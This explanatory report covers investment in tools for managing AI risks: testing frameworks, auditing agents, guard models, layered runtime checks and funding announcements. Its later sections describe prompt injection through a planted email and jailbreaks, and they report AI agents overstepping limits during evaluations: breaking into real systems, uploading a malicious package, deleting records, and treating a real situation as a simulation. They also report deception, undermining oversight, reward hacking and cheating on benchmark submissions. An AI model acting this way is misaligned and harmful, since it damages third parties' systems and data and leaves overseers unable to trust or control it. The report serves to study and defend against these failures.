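# Public and private investment in tools for managing AI risks

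## What counts as a tool for managing AI risks, and who pays for it

Tools for managing AI risks are products and services that find, limit or counter the harm AI can do. Some test models before release. Others screen what people ask a chatbot, fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, or keep the records auditors need. Governments, investors, AI developers and charitable foundations all pay for these tools, and by late 2026 some individual funding announcements were worth hundreds of millions of pounds or dollars.

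In this report, an AI risk tool is software, data or a service whose main purpose is to find, reduce, detect or respond to harm from AI systems or their misuse. A firewall on an AI company's servers counts as ordinary security spending, because it does the same job there as at a bank. A general-purpose language model can find software bugs, but its developer trained it for many other things, so the cost of training it isn't risk spending either. A service that uses the same model to repair security holes in a hospital's software before attackers with similar models find them does qualify. The main-purpose test can be hard to apply, because vendors gain from relabelling old products as AI safety.

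### Securing AI, and using AI for defence

Managing AI risk covers two different activities. Securing AI means protecting AI systems from attack and manipulation, and keeping them from acting outside their permissions. AI for defence means using AI to counter threats such as cyberattacks, pathogens or forged media, including threats that AI has made worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar distinction in December 2025, in draft guidelines for organisations that have to fit AI into their cybersecurity. The draft covers three overlapping areas, which are securing AI systems, AI-enabled cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. A NIST presentation describes the last of these as protecting the enterprise from AI. That work may not use AI at all. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in a review of the evidence that governments initiated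 at a 2023 summit on AI safety, list multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, among the measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

A sandbox is a clear example of securing AI. It is a closed computing environment that limits which files and websites a system can reach, so that a mistake or a hijacked instruction does little damage outside. Google's Big Sleep is a clear example of AI for defence. It is an AI agent that helps researchers look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Some work fits both categories because it uses AI to defend an AI company's own systems. According to India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to security flaws and used its coding tool, Codex, to analyse reported bugs, recreate them in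 controlled settings and develop patches.

The distinction affects what a sum of money buys. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) uses one heading, "AI Security", for both extra funds to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and funds research, and a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The AISI money pays for knowledge about the models, while the laboratory money pays for protection against outbreaks, many of which would have nothing to do with AI. A country could therefore spend heavily on the laboratory and still know very little about the models its citizens use.

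### Four points at which a tool can act

Tools also differ in when they are used, and the earliest are tests run before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score the results, and often compare the score with a threshold the developer set beforehand. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Red-teamers have no fixed list of questions and change their approach after each refusal. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that has, say, only an internet connection. The main users of these tests are frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and government testers such as AISI and its American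 counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. A clean result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Once a model is in use, other tools monitor and restrict it. The most common is the guard model, a classifier that screens another model's inputs, or its outputs before the user sees them. It estimates how likely the text is to fall in a forbidden category and blocks or flags it if the estimate exceeds a cut-off that the operator chooses. A lower cut-off stops more harm but also interferes with more legitimate use. Monitors can also track the hardware a model runs on and its internal computations. AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code or changing records with little human input, are harder to monitor because a monitor that reads only their text may miss what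 they do. The monitor has to check each action (which file, which website, whose password) before it takes effect, or hold it until a person approves.

A guard model doesn't help against someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, and has removed its safeguards. This is the best argument for tools that defend the outside world, because they work whichever model the attacker used. Their aim is usually called AI resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms that AI causes or enables. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help recovery, or adapt society for the next one. For a biological attack, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, detection networks can spot an outbreak early, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics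 can speed the response, and stronger international rules can make a repeat less likely. Most of these ideas are older than modern AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well they work in an AI context.

The remaining tools document a system for auditors and regulators. AI assurance is the testing, auditing and certifying of AI systems to give others grounds for trusting them. Typical software keeps an inventory of the AI systems a company uses, with the risks, test results and approvals for each one, and an auditor compares that record with a law, a standard or the company's own policy. *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, groups vendors under policy and compliance, technical assessments and evaluations, assurance and auditing, and consulting and advisory. The technical assessments would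 count as testing in the sorting used here, and IAPP warns that many vendors work across several categories. Documentation prevents harm only indirectly, by letting outsiders find out that a system is dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different sequence, which starts with methods that shape a model during training, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Developers use these methods while building the model and rarely price or budget for them separately, so a scheme for tracking spending works better if it starts at testing. Both schemes rely on defence in depth, in which an operator combines several imperfect layers of protection so that one catches what another misses.

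### The risks these tools address

The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and most funders use similar categories.

Malicious use includes cyberattacks, where AI systems help find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Defenders can use the same skill, so the net effect is hard to judge. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Another concern is that a model could give a novice expert-level laboratory instructions for making a pathogen. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule this out. The most familiar forms of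 misuse are fraud and forged media, including scams, blackmail, fake intimate images, and invented speech attributed to real people. Cases are plentiful, but there are few systematic figures on how common they are.

Malfunctions range from made-up facts and faulty code to agents that act outside their permissions. In 2026, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, and Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Several of these incidents happened while a specialist firm was evaluating the agents. They were much smaller than what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for that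 but were improving in the relevant areas.

Wider social harm covers lost jobs, weaker critical thinking in people who rely on AI, and dependence on "companion" apps that imitate a friend or partner. Few products address these harms. The usual responses are research, retraining and unemployment insurance, and funders disagree about whether these belong in the same category. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, includes the effects of AI on young people in its resilience programme but runs its work on jobs separately, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

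### Four payers, and four meanings of a sum

Governments pay for public institutes, research grants, prizes and their own defences. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offers researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to a UK government press release. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a project to translate old C code into Rust, a language that rules out a common class of memory errors.

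Venture investors and security companies form the commercial group. Investors buy shares in start-ups that sell AI risk tools, while security companies buy whole start-ups or build the same functions into their existing products. Both expect a return, so they fund tools that customers will pay for. AI developers spend on the safety of their own models and also give outsiders tools, training and model access. Foundations make grants and need no return, so they are well suited to funding work that has no customer. The groups sometimes overlap, as when Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint $2 million fund for research on topics such as watermarks for AI-generated media.

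Headline figures for public and private funding can refer to very different things. A pledge is money someone has promised. An appropriation is money a legislature has legally set aside. A disbursement is money the funder has paid out. Model credits are free or discounted use of a developer's AI models, usually valued at list price.

On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced £100 million for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, together with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The £100 million was then a pledge. It becomes an appropriation when Parliament votes the funds, and a disbursement when a department pays the lab or its suppliers. The credits do not go through these stages. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes them as credits "that can be spent on the use of their models". Suppose the lab runs queries that have a list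 price of £1 million but cost the developer £400,000 in computing. They count as £1 million of the announced credits, but the lab cannot use any of that to hire a virologist. Unspent credits cost the developer almost nothing.

Arab 48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك* (2026) breaks the £200 million into £100 million of computing resources and credits from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, model access and technical support, so not all of it is credits. The headline of Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* adds everything together. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade association techUK, leaves the credits out of its total for AI security, and only this method gives a figure for public money.

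Other figures need the same care. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported a commitment of tools, training and technical aid, which India TV News later described as subsidised AI access over six months. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but the resilience grants it was working to finalise when Zaremba wrote totalled just over $130 million.

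### A short history

Companies selling AI governance services appeared as early as 2010, according to the IAPP. Research funding followed in small amounts. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, divided about $7 million among 37 projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. Content filters came from the moderation of online comments. In 2017 Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, released Perspective, which scored comments by how likely readers were to find them toxic. Today's guard models do much the same for the text that goes into and comes out of a chatbot.

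Governments entered the field in 2023. The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and set up an AI Safety Institute to assess advanced models, and the United States created its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Both later dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then, national security had become a larger part of the case for spending. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) reports that the UK announced a further laboratory in November 2024 to bring together experts from industry, academia and government on what AI means for national security.

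The number of developers with a published framework for managing severe risks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. Agents also moved from demonstrations into everyday products, and money and attention turned to what agents might do with the access they are given. In May 2026, OpenAI offered vetted developers and US government partners a biology model for defensive work (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Two months later, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

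The UK responded in October, when its AI minister said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department would develop ways to respond to and contain agent incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Budget later that month included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* describes as a body to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents.

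## Tools that test models before release

Much of the software that companies and governments use to test AI models before release costs nothing to download. The UK's AISI wrote one of the most widely used packages, the AI developer Anthropic wrote another, and both published the code. Organisations therefore spend much less on buying these tools than on the salaries and computing needed to build and run them.

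### How an evaluation works

The documentation for Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, divides an evaluation into a dataset, one or more solvers, and a scorer. Each row of the dataset is a task with a prompt and a target, which is either the correct answer or guidance for a grader. In one sample, Noah leaves the patio and Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry".

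Solvers run the model on each task. The simplest one sends the prompt and collects the reply. A chain of solvers might ask the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. For an AI agent, the chain also supplies tools and a sandbox for running the model's code. People in the field call this software the harness. It can change the result greatly, since a model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with a command line and a second attempt. Testers looking for a dangerous ability therefore work hard to draw it out, a practice they call elicitation. If they stop too early, they will wrongly report that the model lacks the ability.

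The scorer then marks each reply. A text comparison is enough when the answer is one word. For longer answers, the grader is often another model, which makes its own errors. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical method from July 2025 for checking how reliable such graders are. The software also saves a log of each run so someone can check later whether a success was real.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Testers therefore repeat each test. If an agent breaks into a practice server in 3 of 10 attempts, its observed success rate is 30%, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times in just under 3% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times about as often.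 More runs narrow the interval.

| Successes | Runs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 27–33% |

Three successes in ten runs show that the agent can break in, but they are poor evidence that it is worse than a rival that succeeded five times. If both agents had a true success rate of 40%, their scores would differ by two or more in about half of such comparisons. A tester also can't conclude much about other servers from ten runs on one.

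Even the low end of the interval matters for safety. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of success, succeeds at least once about half the time. If an attack fails in all ten test runs, its true success rate could still be nearly one in three, so a short test with no successes is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Who builds the tools

AISI released Inspect, which it funded with public money, in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion project, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI chose which endorsements to publish,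 but replacing working software takes a lot of work, so Apollo's switch is fairly good evidence of Inspect's quality. Work on the code continues, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) was released on 26 September. A separate London non-profit, Generality Labs, now maintains Inspect Evals, and its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* restricts code changes to pre-approved contributors.

NIST's Dioptra is a test platform that measures how attacks degrade a machine-learning model, for instance when someone plants bad examples in its training data. Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot in 2024, which combines benchmarks and red-teaming for companies that build applications on language models.

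Microsoft and NVIDIA each offer a free tool built only for red-teaming. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks that take several attempts. The tester sets a goal, and the software sends prompts, disguises them (by translating or encoding them, for example), scores the replies and uses the scores to choose the next attempt. NVIDIA's garak works more like the scanners that security teams run on networks. It sends a library of known attacks and checks the replies for signs that one has worked. A scanner is easy to run after every change to a model, but it will mostly find weaknesses that somebody has already described.

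Auditing agents are meant to find problems that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's Petri is the best known. A tester writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An "auditor" model invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model calls. It can roll the conversation back and try another approach. When the conversation ends, a "judge" model scores the transcript against a fixed rubric. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial of 111 such instructions on 14 frontier models. The trial drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

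Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January and measures to make audits more realistic. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and says AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The third version lets testers change the auditor and the target separately, and connects Petri to Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

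Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that others would be more likely to see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Its *Inspect Petri* now includes over 170 scenarios, and Meridian Labs lists AISI's red team as a partner. Sharing one set of tools saves money, but an error in them could distort the results of several companies and governments at once.

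*ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing auditors, when asked to play malicious users, either refuse or fail to draw out harmful work, so developers underestimate catastrophic risk. It proposes an auditor that plays a criminal with a real-world goal and tests agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

A neutral tool is of limited use if outsiders can't run it on an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers grant deeper access, they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results are published.

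### Looking inside the model

The tools above test a model by what it writes and does. Interpretability tools instead examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it works. In a common method, researchers record the activations for text that involves a concept and text that does not, then look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then check how strongly the pattern appears during a new task. They can also add or remove the pattern, which is called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

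When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, its researchers found internal patterns associated with being in a test. They suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. Reading transcripts alone would not have revealed this, because the model's good behaviour partly depended on these patterns, which did not always show in its written output.

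Evidence from interpretability is usually less clear. In 2026, when Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems, its interpretability work "weakly suggested" that statements by one model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes conflicted with its internal state or were more confident than that state indicated. Such evidence is a reason to look further, but it would not by itself support a decision to release or withhold a model. Interpretability also requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

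### Using tests to repair models

A test with a reliable score can also guide repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten faults, mostly in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads.

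The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them surveyed the research literature, and then five worked in parallel on a single fault for up to 48 hours, with access to each other's work, which they could extend. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the outcome on three to five benchmarks. The researchers withheld one more benchmark from the agents to check whether improvements carried over to new tests. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

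For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

A model that moves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by doing well on only one. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

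Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on one of the faults, and was given up to eight hours. They produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the hardware for training.

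Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because scores vary by chance, the highest will tend to overstate how good the method is. In Anthropic's published figures for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

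The monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 submitted methods for cheating. Most of the 39 were unchanged methods, resubmitted for another chance at a higher score. A larger limitation is that the agents need a benchmark. They have no score to improve when a fault is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was optimising its score on the same Petri audits that the researchers used to judge the result, so the comparison probably overstates how well the agent did.

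### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell Petri transcripts from real ones in audits for reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The audits scored 4.6% for realism when the auditor had to invent everything, and 32.8% when the researchers gave it real instructions, tool definitions and code.

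The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps being tested had not improved the models' behavior. But at a score of 32.8%, most audits are still easy to distinguish from real use, so the experiment can't rule out that the models would act differently in a fully convincing setting.

Several newer methods reduce how much the auditor has to invent. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside the coding products that customers use, such as Claude Code or Codex, with their real instructions and tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) combines this approach with extra computing, which the auditor uses to criticise and rewrite its own messages. Together the two techniques tripled the realism score and made the target models much less likely to say that they were being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic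 settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from the record of a real coding session, but records of ordinary work contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that testers worry about most.

### Tasks that are too easy, or wrong

A test also stops being useful when models pass nearly all of it. The best-known example is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model rarely fails, the results give little information about where that point is. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.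 METR (2026) acknowledged in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR has responded mainly by writing harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents results from a new suite of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But harder tasks are expensive. At $150 an hour, timing one person on one 40-hour task costs $6,000.

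Some of the new tasks also need people to grade them. In one, METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relied on a report by MIT Technology Review. If that is right, people will still have to write the next generation of tests.

An easier response is to require higher success rates on the existing tasks. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's earlier suite still had plenty of room to measure improvement if a model had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. This works only up to a point, because a high threshold leaves little tolerance for faulty tasks. If the answer key to a 100-question test has 5 errors, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, and one that scores 100 has probably seen the key.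 METR dropped flawed tasks when it rebuilt its suite in January 2026, and Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a fault in Inspect Evals to send logs demonstrating it, but both practices only address errors that someone notices.

METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and each was worse value than a person above its horizon.

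Even a test suite with plenty of hard, correct tasks may be a poor predictor of performance on real work. METR (2026) cautioned in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on everyday research.

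### Tests that caused incidents

Some tests have caused damage. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during one, and Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all four exercises, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released products, as is standard in such tests.

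Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth, from January, only when assembling records to share with METR.

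Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model carried on unless the proof was unambiguous. Realistic tests may make this problem worse, since a model that has seen many convincing simulations has more reason to treat a real situation as simulated.

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for this kind of misbehaviour, including an exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the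 result applies outside the test.

Better isolation is the more dependable remedy, because it works whatever the model believes. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In its playbook, AISI likewise tells testers to match containment to the risk of the work. Anthropic has also given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff, which is far more than outside testers usually get.

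## Tools that watch and restrict AI systems in use

Testers can't try everything that people will later ask of a model, so operators also check requests while the system is running. Each request passes through several checks, an approach called defence in depth.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to find a supplier's invoice in a shared mailbox and pay it, but a fraudster has sent the mailbox an email telling any AI that reads it to pay a different account. The email contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model processes.

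The input filter scores the worker's message, and the operator's software uses the score to pass the message on or block it. This message is harmless, so it goes through. The fraudster's instruction arrives only when the agent opens the mailbox, so a filter that scores only what users type will miss it. The operator can also run the filter on emails and web pages, but scoring more text produces more false alarms.

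The model receives whatever gets past the filter and returns an answer or a refusal. Developers train it to refuse using people's ratings of sample answers and attacks they have run on it themselves. Repeated attempts often get past these refusals. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that prompt injections were succeeding less often than before, but that attackers who had ten attempts still got through about half the time.

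The output filter scores the reply before the user sees it. It works best on text that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for making a pathogen. In the invoice example, the reply may say only that the agent has paid the supplier, and nothing in that sentence would trigger the filter.

The permission check receives a proposed action, here a payment with an amount and a destination, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person". A rule might allow payments of up to £500 to accounts already on the supplier list and hold everything else. This rule would stop the diverted payment even if the model had followed the injected instructions. The check fails when the rules are too broad, or when the agent can get the same result by a route that no rule covers. It also fails if the worker has to confirm forty actions a day and stops reading them.

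Logging software records the request, the scores, the reply and each action. It doesn't stop an action as it happens, and the log is of little use if several agents share one login or an agent can alter the log. Alerting software then searches the log for events that match a rule or depart from the usual pattern, such as two held payments to unknown accounts within an hour, and notifies whoever is on duty. That person decides whether to ignore the alert, block the account or stop the agent. They can get it wrong because they are short of time, don't know what the agent was supposed to be doing, or lack the authority to stop it.

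Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but about 10% if the same disguise fooled all three. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have broken multi-layered defences with attacks built to defeat each layer in turn.

### How a guard model learns what to block

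The input and output filters are usually guard models, which developers train on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Training takes many examples, so developers often have a language model write them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a written description of the kinds of content that the developer forbids and permits. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the developers add altered versions of them. They also include many harmless requests and replies so that the classifier learns not to block them. When a new threat appears, they edit the constitution and generate new data.

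Anthropic trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores the reply as the model produces it, so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through. This classifier stopped many common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier.

A reply can look harmless on its own but be harmful as the answer to an earlier question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, therefore scores each reply together with the conversation around it. To save computing, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic also added probes, small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations. It says the system resists jailbreaks while meeting the limits on cost and false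 alarms for a commercial product. OpenAI has used a similar first stage for biology, a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation is about biology.

Some guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their prompt, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document instead of retraining the model. But guards that reason before they answer are slow and expensive to run on every message. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues for a small classifier that processes the text in a single pass, and reports that it costs about a hundred times less per call. The classifier is also cheaper to retrain when a policy changes, because a reasoning guard needs new worked explanations as well as new labels.

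*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, measures a guard's false positive rate, the share of safe content it flags, separately from its false negative rate, the share of unsafe content it passes as safe. Raising the guard's cut-off for flagging content lowers the first rate and raises the second. NVIDIA's Aegis guard, for example, comes in a defensive and a permissive version. In *ExpGuard*'s (2026) comparison, the defensive version missed 16.2% of harmful prompts on average and the permissive one 29.4%.

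### Measured results

Developers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight guard model trained by a constitutional method. The larger version, with 4 billion parameters, reached 92.3% precision and 92.2% recall across seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. A version one-fifth the size reached 91.8% and 90.5%, so the extra computing mainly adds a little recall. Both did worst on abusive conversation, where hostile and harmless messages use similar words. The developers reported these figures themselves.

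*Exstill* (2026) compared six guards, including two of its own, on the same items. Its 4-billion-parameter guard wrongly flagged 9.8% of the items in a false-alarm test, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 score in English was 13 to 15 points lower than the 4-billion-parameter guard's, so it probably raises few false alarms partly because it misses more harm. The developers chose the tests and were evaluating their own guards, so their lead deserves some scepticism, but the large gaps between the other guards are harder to dismiss.

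In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best four guards had F1 scores between 82.75 and 84.91. The developers' own guard again came first, but its lead of 0.08 points over the runner-up is too small to justify choosing one over the other. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful text above harmless text, but on two benchmarks its F1 score for prompts fell behind because its cut-off for flagging text was badly placed. An operator might get much better results from the same guard by adjusting the cut-off to its own traffic.

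That comparison also included harmless text containing words typical of prompt injections. Qwen3Guard and two other guards flagged more of it as the number of such words rose. This is a problem for security staff, who routinely use those words.

Guards also go out of date. *ExpGuard* found that Meta's original Llama Guard, from 2023, missed 40.5% of harmful prompts and 58.2% of harmful replies on average. A company still using it has much weaker protection than its records suggest.

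### Why most alarms are false

A filter's precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to its precision in use, because harmful material is much rarer in real traffic than in benchmarks. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter then flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are real.

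If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the batch takes about 425 hours. If the million requests are one day's traffic, the service needs 53 people working eight-hour shifts. At $40 an hour, their wages come to about $17,000, or roughly $180 for each harmful request they find. Many guard models are free to download, so reviewers can easily cost more than the model.

Catching more harmful requests hardly changes the share of alarms that are false. A filter that caught all 100 would add five real alarms and leave the 5,000 false ones. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference, as the other two rows of this table show with invented but plausible rates.

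| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful requests missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 5 | 425 hours |
| Higher cut-off: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% | 20 | 48 hours |
| The original filter, then a second that keeps 95% of true alarms and 2% of false ones | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 | 16 hours |

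The two-stage arrangement does best, which helps explain why Anthropic adopted one. It depends on the second filter making different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the same requests, most of the 5,000 false alarms will remain.

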